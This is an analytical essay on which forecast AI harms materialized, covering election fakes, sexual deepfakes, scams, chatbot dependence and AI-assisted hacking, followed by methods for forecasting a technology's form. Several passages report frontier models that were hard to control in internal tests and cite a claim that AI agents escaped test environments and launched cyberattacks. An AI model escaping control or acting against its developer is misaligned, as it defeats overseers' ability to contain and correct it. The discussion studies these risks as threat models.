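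The evidence that models were being held back for safety became much stronger in November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training stronger models. The sources also said that some of the models were difficult or impossible to control even in internal tests. If so, keeping them inside the company prevents misuse by customers but leaves the danger that Yudkowsky acted out in 2002, and the system is now in contact with many people and programs instead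 of one guard at a keyboard.

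## Which predicted AI harms appeared, and in what form

By March 2022, developers had been using GPT-3 through OpenAI's API for almost two years, and OpenAI could compare its fears about misuse with what had happened. According to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI first designed its rules and monitoring to catch misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware (harmful software) from Codex, then the name of a related model that wrote computer code. OpenAI later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

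OpenAI had also expected propaganda to take the form of long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It therefore limited the length of GPT-3's output. In a later pilot study, the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

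OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The list was fairly good, but OpenAI admitted in 2022 that some kinds of misuse it had anticipated were more common than it expected. It gave no counts, so outsiders cannot check how common each kind was.

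*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to leave time for studying the risks. When OpenAI published the largest version in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Those nine months were a weak test of the risks, because only about half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects. A propagandist would still have had to pay someone to sort through them.

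People who misuse a model, like those who supply it, need some return on their effort. A seller of useless pills earns money from every sale, and people who enjoy racist role-play need no other reward. Propagandists need a sponsor who will keep paying for results that are hard to measure. In 2019, a forecaster who considered who would pay for each misuse on OpenAI's list might have ranked spam as the most likely.

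### Political deception

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and warned that AI was amplifying the problem. Dozens of countries held elections that year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in Wired's database of election cases. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate who had lost his voice, for instance, openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. They estimated that someone could have made each of the other 39 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

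Other counts were also low. IET (2024) reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election in summer 2024, and another 11 in the French and European elections combined. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the institute found far more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections.

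Kapoor and Narayanan's price comparison works better for one fake than for many. The best-known case of 2024 was a recording that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, its maker said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. A human impersonator could have done the job nearly as well for a hypothetical $300. But at these rates, a campaign that wanted 10,000 different recordings, each addressed to one voter, would have paid $10,000 with AI and $3 million without it.

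Their stronger argument, which they had made before the 2024 elections, is that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an influence operation spends $20,000 on writing and pictures and $80,000 on building up accounts, buying advertisements and courting editors. If AI made the writing and pictures free, the total cost would fall by only a fifth.

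Most of the operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 fit this argument. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-generated posts. Some got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more than the text. OpenAI uses a six-point scale to rate how far operations spread. It gave a 1 to the Chinese campaigns in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), whose posts drew little or no response. In August it gave a low 3 to the Russian campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which was built around a fake think tank.

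In October OpenAI reported two operations that had done much better, a Russian one it rated 5 and an Iranian one it rated 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) calls them OpenAI's first high-impact cases. The Russians ran a research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. They also faked a recording of a Bolivian water company employee, which led to an official denial. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

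The Iranians invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, almost 100 of which appeared in small and medium-sized outlets. This was close to the form of propaganda that OpenAI had first worried about and then played down in 2022. The operation also exposes a weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. If so, AI did make distribution easier, because an accepted article reaches the outlet's readers. The articles drew few comments, though, and OpenAI's scale measures how far a story spreads rather than how many people it persuades.

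In the American midterm elections of 2026, AI-generated content mostly reached voters in a more ordinary form, as political advertisements. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites the Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considers its count almost certainly too low. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, had projected spending of $10.8 billion for the whole cycle, so the AI-generated advertisements counted made up a little over 1% of the projected total.

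*More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of these advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Forecasters correctly predicted that people would fake pictures of politicians, but many expected a foreign agency or an anonymous prankster to do it. The main payers were campaigns that already had the money to reach voters. The advertisements cost more than $600,000 each on average, and most of that presumably went to airtime, which AI does not make cheaper.

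Campaigns have also begun trying to influence the answers chatbots give voters. Xinhua cites a survey that found one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election information in an AI search summary. A left-wing group offers a service that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. Lanier described this in the 1990s, when he predicted agencies that would specialize in influencing other people's agents, but OpenAI's 2019 list included nothing like it.

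### Faked images and voices

Most people who made deepfakes were making pornography, while officials worried about fake speeches by presidents. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 posted sexual videos with actresses' faces pasted in. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. Forecasters could have predicted the main harm from what people were already doing with the technology.

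Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution hardly applies to fake nude pictures. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl can do great harm if 30 classmates see it, even if all of them know it is fake, whereas a political fake has to reach many voters and usually has to convince them.

In 2017, making a sexual deepfake took a good computer, many photographs of the victim and some patience. Later, users could pay for a "nudify" app that needed only one photograph, and the victims were increasingly people they knew. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-protection organization, one in eight American teenagers knew someone who had been targeted this way. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made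 about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The capability was several years old by then, but X let users easily apply it to photographs on the network and share the results there.

The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Much of that increase probably reflects the arrival of better video models. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

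Many people expected criminals to use AI to imitate the voice or face of someone the victim knows, and some have. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. But according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the criminals OpenAI has found mainly fitted AI into methods they already used, asking it to translate, write messages and produce content for fake websites.

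In one scam that OpenAI shut down, probably run from Cambodia, AI and human staff shared the work. The operators bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men who clicked and sent them to Telegram. There, human staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks". ChatGPT also translated between the Chinese-speaking supervisors and their Indonesian-speaking workers. The operators' notes suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

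AI probably helps scammers more than propagandists, because much of the work in a romance scam is holding long conversations with victims, and a language model can take over a large part of those conversations. The victims' payments also fund further scams.

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte forecast that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, or 32% growth a year. That growth rate implied losses of about $21.4 billion in 2025, close to the nearly $21 billion in reported internet crime losses that the FBI counted that year. But complaints that mentioned AI made up about $893 million of the FBI's total, or 4%. The true share must be higher, since few victims can tell whether a machine translated the messages they received. Still, we can't conclude from these figures that AI caused the growth, because reported losses had been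 rising quickly for years.

People also use AI against fraud. OpenAI estimates that users ask ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them. The estimate compares only how often each happens, and one successful scam can cost a victim more than many checks save.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

OpenAI's 2019 announcement also listed four beneficial uses, including "more capable dialogue agents". Emotional dependence on chatbots grew out of this use, and nothing on the list of malicious uses resembled it. It can develop when a product works as intended and a user comes to rely on it too much, without any criminal or propagandist being involved.

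Others had anticipated this. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that short exposure to such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned in a survey of language model risks that users might trust humanlike chatbots too much and confide in them. OpenAI raised the possibility of emotional reliance when it described GPT-4o's risks in 2024.

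In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two groups may overlap. With 800 million weekly users, each figure came to about 1.2 million people. The figure for suicidal conversations does not measure harm that ChatGPT caused, because many people would have had such thoughts anyway and some may have found help in the conversation.

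In the best experiment so far, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025 had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal or other topics. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The cause is partly unclear, because participants chose how much time to spend, and people who are becoming lonelier may well talk to a chatbot more. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues, who also studied the manipulative farewells of companion apps, found that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person.

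Lawsuits describe the worst cases in detail but can't show how common they are. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, which ran the companion chatbot he had become attached to. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle her case and several others. A settlement does not establish what caused a death. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, and seven more suits against the company followed that November. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. The suits led Character.AI to stop letting minors hold open-ended conversations and OpenAI to add parental controls.

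Raine had begun by using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Weizenbaum's program played a therapist, and many later writers imagined a robot or program built to be a companion. Companion apps exist, and their makers have a commercial reason to encourage attachment. But more users may well have become attached to a general assistant that they first opened for another purpose. To foresee this, a forecaster had to expect that people would use the same free product for homework and for talking about their despair.

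### Cyberattack

Forecasters did better on hacking. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Brundage and colleagues at several universities and organizations, including OpenAI, predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that required skilled people. It expected AI to search for software flaws automatically and to write convincing phishing messages tailored to each victim. The report described the tasks and the users well, though criminals began using AI for phishing years before it became good at finding flaws.

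For several years, evidence of harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks was modest. IT Brew (2025) reported in October that OpenAI saw no sign of attackers using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, though only a few of the attempts succeeded.

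AI then became very good at finding security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed.

If attackers exploit a steady share of a growing number of recorded flaws, the number they exploit also grows. At 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, they would exploit 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. However, the recorded total includes the flaws that defenders found and reported, so it reflects protection as well as danger. A rise in successful break-ins would be better evidence of harm, but victims often keep break-ins quiet or do not know about them.

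Hacking was easier to forecast partly because attackers face few obstacles to using AI for it. They can test at once whether a break-in works, and they don't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. Developers also had a commercial reason to train their models heavily on programming, and those skills carry over to hacking.

### How much each risk depends on the product

Emotional dependence is a risk that grows with the number of users. A rough formula for it is:

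people harmed = users × share of users harmed

An attachment rate of 0.15% would have meant 15 people if OpenAI had sold GPT-4o only to 10,000 professionals, but with a billion users it means 1.5 million. The rate also depends on the product, including whether it remembers past conversations, whether its developer trained it on users' approval, and whether children can open an account. Someone who forecast the mass-market product would therefore have most of what they need to estimate this risk. The same is true of errors in everyday advice, and largely of sexual images, because Grok's users made millions of them only after X made it easy.

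Other risks need only a few capable people who want to do harm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 20 groups want to carry out a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and each independently has a 5% chance of obtaining a good enough model and succeeding with it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The hundreds of millions of people who use the same model to edit letters don't affect this probability. Even if chatbots had failed as a consumer product, these groups might still have obtained the model through an API, theft, or an open-weight release.

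The terms of access do matter for such risks. If the developer's vetting kept out 18 of the 20 groups, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 10%. But every capable supplier would have to do the same for the risk to fall that far. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. The user's later reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

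Influence operations also need only a few people, but they depend on other companies' products to reach an audience. A forecaster would learn more about them by studying how social networks and small news sites choose what to publish than by studying how chatbots are designed.

A third group of risks can arise inside the developer before it releases a model, while it is using the model internally or still testing it. A spy could steal the model, a few executives could use it to gain power over others, or the model could act against its developer's wishes. Toluse Olorunnipa of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), writes that in the summer of 2026 large groups of AI agents escaped the systems where developers were testing them and launched advanced cyberattacks.

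A forecast of what the public will be able to buy can mislead about risks such as theft and loss of control. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, customers can't become attached to it, but these other risks may even grow as staff use the model for more of their work. A forecaster needs to know what the model can do, what permissions staff give it, and how closely they watch it.

Subscriptions to the mass-market product help pay for the next model, so a revenue forecast can help predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive. It helps very little in predicting what a hostile group or an unreliable model will then do with them.

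### When a predicted harm does not appear

A harm may fail to appear because someone prevented it. Before the 2024 election, Meta refused 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of leading American politicians, according to DIGIT. Some of those pictures would have been jokes, but others might have deceived people. If a warning leads companies to add safeguards that work, calling the forecast simply wrong would be unfair.

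We can test this explanation by looking at cases where safeguards were weak. When Meta released its LLaMA language model openly in 2023, news outlets reported fears of a flood of misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan say they have seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with it or any other language model. Chatbots' safeguards also sometimes failed. The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, tested popular chatbots during 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most could not recognize AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves. Prevention can therefore explain only part of why there was less political deception than predicted. It explains much more for sexual images, because the Grok episode showed how many people would make them once a large platform let them.

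Covert harm is also hard to count. OpenAI can find only the operations that use its own models, and it probably catches the careless ones first. The Russians who had ChatGPT write reports for their bosses, for example, helped OpenAI find them. But an operation that changed many people's minds would have to reach many people, and someone would probably notice the message, even without knowing who sent it. Undercounting is therefore a stronger objection for fraud, espionage and theft, where offenders can gain while reaching few people, than for mass propaganda.

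Fakes can also cause a kind of harm that counting them would not measure. If voters know that any recording might be false, a politician can dismiss a real one, which would be harmful even if nobody believed any fakes. Specialists raise this worry in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026).

A few years without a rare catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 5% a year, four years would pass without one about 81% of the time (0.95^4). Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2022 thought the yearly chance was equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Four years without a catastrophe have a probability of 96% in the first case and 66% in the second, so at the end of 2026 the forecaster should still give the 10% figure a chance of about 41%. This calculation assumes that the risk stayed the same, but for most of those years models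 were much weaker than the ones developers have now, so the period is weaker evidence about the next four years than the calculation suggests.

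## How to forecast the form a technology will take

In July 1937 a US government committee named 13 inventions that it thought might soon change how Americans lived. The list, reprinted in Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937), begins with the mechanical cotton picker, air-conditioning and plastics. The list came from a report by a group led by the sociologist William Ogburn. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), Benoît Godin's study of Ogburn, calls the report the first exercise in technological forecasting.

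All three of these inventions spread widely, so naming a device in advance can work. It is easiest when the buyer is obvious, as cotton growers were for the picker. Forecasters need other methods when several devices could do the same job, or when nobody knows what a new device is for.

### Start with the need

*On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) reports that S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist influenced by Ogburn, wrote his master's thesis on past predictions that had come true. Gilfillan is usually credited with the idea of *equivalent inventions*, which are different devices that would meet the same need. A forecaster who cannot tell which device will succeed may still be able to predict that one of them will. In the example associated with the idea, the need is to land an aircraft in fog.

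Landing in fog is a good example because inventors around 1930 were trying many methods. TIME's *Aeronautics Fog Eye* mentioned sensitive altimeters, audible radio signals and a plan to show the pilot a television picture of a model airport. Rowe (1929), in *Flying and Landing in Fog*, pointed out that a satisfactory helicopter would reduce fog to an inconvenience. Short Wave Craft's *Planes Can Land in Fog! Thanks to Short Waves* (1931) described radio beams much like those airports still use. During the Second World War, controllers began to watch aircraft on radar and talk the pilots down.

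Suppose a forecaster in 1931 knew of eight methods and gave each a 20% chance of working (these figures are invented). Any one method would probably fail, but if the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%.

We can learn little about form from this forecast. With helicopters, the aircraft's owner would have paid for the solution, whereas radio beams required airports to install transmitters and airlines to install receivers. The forecaster has to compare costs to choose between them. For example, the British cleared fog from runways by burning petrol beside them. The Irish Times' *Seeking an aeronautical window in the fog* explains that this worked but was far too expensive, because clearing thick fog could take about 1,000 megawatts, the output of a small power station. An engineer could have estimated the power needed before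 anyone built the burners.

Ogburn made this kind of comparison in 1947 for a machine that would print a newspaper at home from a radio signal. He noted, in a passage reproduced in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, that an ordinary printed newspaper was a cheap substitute. Farmers had more reason to buy the machine because their papers arrived late, but many had no electricity, and those who did might prefer to spend the money on something else. He made no firm prediction, but these were good reasons to doubt that many people would buy it. Gilfillan's *Invention and the Patent System* (1964) still listed the home-printed newspaper among neglected fundamental inventions, although radio and television were by then bringing news into homes without paper.

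Starting with the need works less well when the capability comes first. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) describes invention as linking a need with an effect that can satisfy it, and inventors can start with either. The need came first in the case of fog, but the laser and the language model were effects that could serve many needs, so a forecaster would do better to watch what early users do with them.

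### Write out the sequence of events

A *scenario* is an account of how events might unfold, usually year by year, with each step following from the ones before. Its main advantage is that the writer has to fill in details that a general prediction leaves out. If Kokotajlo had been required to say who would pay for each product in his scenario and roughly what it would cost per hour, he would probably have left out the game-playing assistant.

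Details also make a scenario more convincing than it should be. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break in relations cannot be more likely than a break in relations alone.

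Writers can reduce this problem by assigning probabilities to several scenarios. They can also make a narrower forecast that assumes one of the scenarios. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a summer 2026 survey that included such forecasts. Experts thought American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up chatbots for a month in 2026. They expected the figure to reach $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress was rapid.

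We can learn very little about the business model from such figures. The same article cites experiments from 2019 in which people valued search engines at about $17,530 a year, although it was advertisers who paid for them.

### Ask a panel about use

The RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi method* for questioning groups of experts. As the National Research Council describes it, the experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. The organizers then send everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts may revise their answers. This repeats until the answers settle. The method prevents one forceful person from dominating, but some researchers think it suppresses valuable minority opinions. That would be a serious fault when forecasting the form a technology will take, because only one panelist may have thought of how it will eventually be used.

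In a 1964 RAND survey, experts were roughly right about air traffic control, automated subway trains and computerized taxes. Evans still concludes from the survey that when technology changes fundamentally, people "make predictions about the wrong things". Part of the problem was that RAND asked its panel for scientific breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which invites answers about whether a technology will arrive rather than the form it will take.

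The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also includes questions about how AI will be used. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. The original panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 *superforecasters*, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

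| Share in the United States | Starting figure | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Adults using AI for companionship daily | 6% | 15% |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% |

The forecast for work looks cautious. The share of hours reached 5.7% by August 2025, nine months after the starting figure. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would be about 17% at the end of 2030, almost exactly what the experts expect. If it instead grew by the same percentage each month, it would pass 18% in the spring of 2028.

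The forecast that driverless cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 is bolder. Waymo provided about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. If the total number of ride-hailing trips hardly changed over that period, the driverless share had risen to about 0.7%. To reach 20%, it would have to double every year for almost five years. That is close to Waymo's recent pace, but doubling usually gets harder as a fleet grows. The superforecasters' median forecast was 8%, and the public's was 12%.

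The companionship forecast is harder to check. In 2025, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but this figure doesn't measure how many people sent them. Someone who sends a chatbot 50 messages about work during the day and confides in it every evening counts as a daily user by LEAP's definition.

All three questions specify the form in advance. A forecast of the driverless share of ride-hailing trips can't show that families will buy driverless cars instead. A count of the human work hours "assisted" by AI may leave out the work an agent does while its owner sleeps. A better survey would first ask panelists to list possible products and who would pay for them, keep the unusual answers, and then ask for probabilities.

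It may not matter much which experts take part. LEAP compared the forecasts of different professions 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, not far from what chance would produce. This fits Wise's finding that expertise in the subject did not improve accuracy, although groups that agree can all be wrong. One of the panel's forecasts about capability may prove too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted in spring 2026 that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

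Panels can also help forecasters avoid cherry-picking historical analogies. The National Research Council describes a procedure by Green and Armstrong in which at least five experts list similar cases and rate how closely each resembles the new one. An administrator then applies a rule chosen in advance, such as predicting the same outcome as in the closest case. Someone who wants to compare AI with electricity would have to explain why electricity is a better match than the spreadsheet.

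### A worked forecast: personal shopping agents

The future of AI shopping was still open in December 2026. OpenAI had dropped its first checkout and launched a wallet for its agents, while Amazon kept outside agents off its site. A forecast needs a question that someone can eventually settle, such as which form of AI help will account for the largest value of American online purchases in the last three months of 2029. There are at least four candidates:

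- Referral: a general chatbot recommends a product, and the shopper buys it on the retailer's site.
- Store assistant: the retailer's own AI finds the product and takes the order.
- Approved buyer: a general agent orders from many retailers, and the user approves each purchase.
- Standing buyer: a general agent buys whatever the household needs within a budget, without asking each time.

Some purchases will involve two of these forms. If ChatGPT sends a shopper to Walmart and Walmart's assistant takes the order, the rule could be to count the purchase under the form that completes it. The forecaster should also say in advance whose sales estimates they will use, and who will settle the question if the estimates conflict.

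Advertisers already pay for referral by buying clicks in ChatGPT, though the early returns are poor. Retailers can pay for a store assistant out of any extra sales it produces. Subscribers fund the approved buyer for now, because OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made with its wallet. Nobody has yet shown who would pay for a standing buyer. Its supplier might charge shops commissions, but would then have a reason to make it buy too much or favor the shops that pay best.

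Competition for attention also favors the first two forms. Amazon earns more than $50 billion a year from advertising, much of it from brands that want browsing shoppers to notice their products. An agent that goes straight to the right item doesn't look at advertisements. Retailers therefore have good reason to welcome a chatbot that sends them customers and to block an agent that shops on customers' behalf.

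A referral is easy to integrate, since it needs little more than a link and accurate product information. A retailer building its own assistant already controls the catalog, coupons and returns. An approved buyer has to work on thousands of sites, including some whose owners don't want it there, and its user must still check every order. A standing buyer saves the user more effort, but it also needs current information about the household's preferences, such as whether the family still likes oat milk.

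Referrals and store assistants face few legal obstacles because the retailer is still the seller, though referrals are subject to rules on labeling advertisements. Outside agents face more obstacles. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. American law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorized charges, but it is unclear whether a mistaken purchase by the cardholder's own agent would count as unauthorized.

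A forecaster could start by giving each form a probability of 0.25 and then adjust for these differences. The largest uncertainty about the approved buyer is whether Amazon will allow it. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that Amazon will do so by 2029, and that the approved buyer has a 0.5 chance of becoming the main form if Amazon does and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. Its overall probability is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. The other figures below are rougher judgments.

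| Form | Probability | Early sign to watch for by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 0.4 | Visits from chatbots produce as many sales as visits from search engines |
| Store assistant | 0.3 | Large retailers report that a tenth of orders go through their own AI |
| Approved buyer | 0.2 | Amazon admits outside agents, or OpenAI offers its wallet to free users |
| Standing buyer | 0.1 | Card companies agree to cover agents' mistakes |

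The forecaster changes the probabilities when these signs appear. If Amazon opened its site tomorrow, the approved buyer's probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the other three would share the remaining 0.5. The standing buyer has the lowest probability partly because Echo owners could order household goods by voice for years but mostly used the device to set timers.

### How to score it

The *Brier score* measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. For each form, the scorer takes the difference between the forecast probability and 1 if the form occurred, or 0 if it did not, then squares the differences and adds them up. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

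Suppose store assistants win. A forecaster who was confident in referrals and gave the four forms 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score:

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.49 + 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.32

The forecast of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would do much better, although it also ranked referrals first:

(0.4 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.70

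If referrals win instead, the confident forecaster scores 0.12 and the cautious one 0.50. One question is therefore not enough to tell who forecasts better, and a fair comparison needs dozens. If the cautious probabilities are correct, the cautious forecaster will average 0.70 over many such questions and the confident one 0.84. Someone who knows nothing and gives every option a probability of 0.25 will score 0.75. The cautious forecaster's knowledge improves the average score by only 0.05 points, while overconfidence makes the other forecaster score worse than someone who knows nothing.

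### Acting before the form is clear

A legislator cannot wait for dozens of questions to resolve. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

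Ogburn was more hopeful. He and Gilfillan had estimated a median of 33 years between the origin of an invention and its readiness for sale, and the 1937 report argued that the delay before full use left enough time "for study and planning". That may still be true of hospitals, where adoption is slow, but it is much less true of a chatbot that gains a million users in five days.

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to reverse. A law can expire after three years unless the legislature renews it, or take effect only when an early sign appears. For instance, a legislature could decide now who pays for a standing buyer's mistakes but apply the rule only once such agents handle 1% of online purchases, so that the rule would do almost no harm if they never reach that share.

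The philosopher Seth Lazar suggests another way to work with weak forecasts. He would mostly confine the ethics of future AI to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Within it, he would ask what dangers and opportunities a plausible new capability would create if it entered today's economy, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, agents would tend to concentrate power further in an economy dominated by a few large platforms, even if other forces eventually outweighed that tendency. Lanier asked the same kind of question when he asked who would want to influence a software agent.

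It is harder to tell how far ahead we can forecast when the AI in question would transform the whole of society. Lazar thinks even this AI may be close enough to forecast, because it would probably resemble current systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a world much like ours. The last assumption seems the weakest. If AI changed institutions quickly, we could use today's institutions to forecast its first effects, but they would be a poor guide to later ones.

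### What rules should be tied to

People who agree that AI needs rules disagree about what should trigger them. A rule can apply to models above a certain level of capability or to particular uses. Governments can also put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from any source.

The case for capability rules is strongest where harm can occur before there is a product. A thief can steal a model that nobody outside the company has used, and a model can escape from an internal test. A law about hiring or medicine would not apply to either event. Capability rules also rely on forecasts of when a technology will arrive, which have been fairly good in computing. But lawmakers need something to measure, and computing power is a crude measure of danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented rate),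 a model that needs 10^25 operations today will need about 10^24 in two years. It would then fall below a threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act while being just as capable.

Supporters of regulating AI by use can point out that the same model is harmless when it edits a letter and may be dangerous when it reads a medical scan. The people who know most about scans work in hospitals and at medical regulators, which already test devices and decide who is liable. Regulating by use also means that people who only edit letters don't have to pay for safeguards meant for hospitals. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to list the uses. The first draft of the AI Act had no suitable category for a general chatbot, and a list written in 2021 would probably have left out teenagers confiding in a homework helper.

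Resilience requires the least foresight. Narayanan and Kapoor favor it because nobody can reliably keep a capability from spreading, and because defenses such as faster software repairs work whether or not the attacker uses AI. For example, calling back before sending $25 million protects a bank from both a faked video call and ordinary fraud. The argument is strong where society can absorb the first few failures and learn from them, but much weaker for an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions. The case for controlling the capability itself is therefore strongest there.

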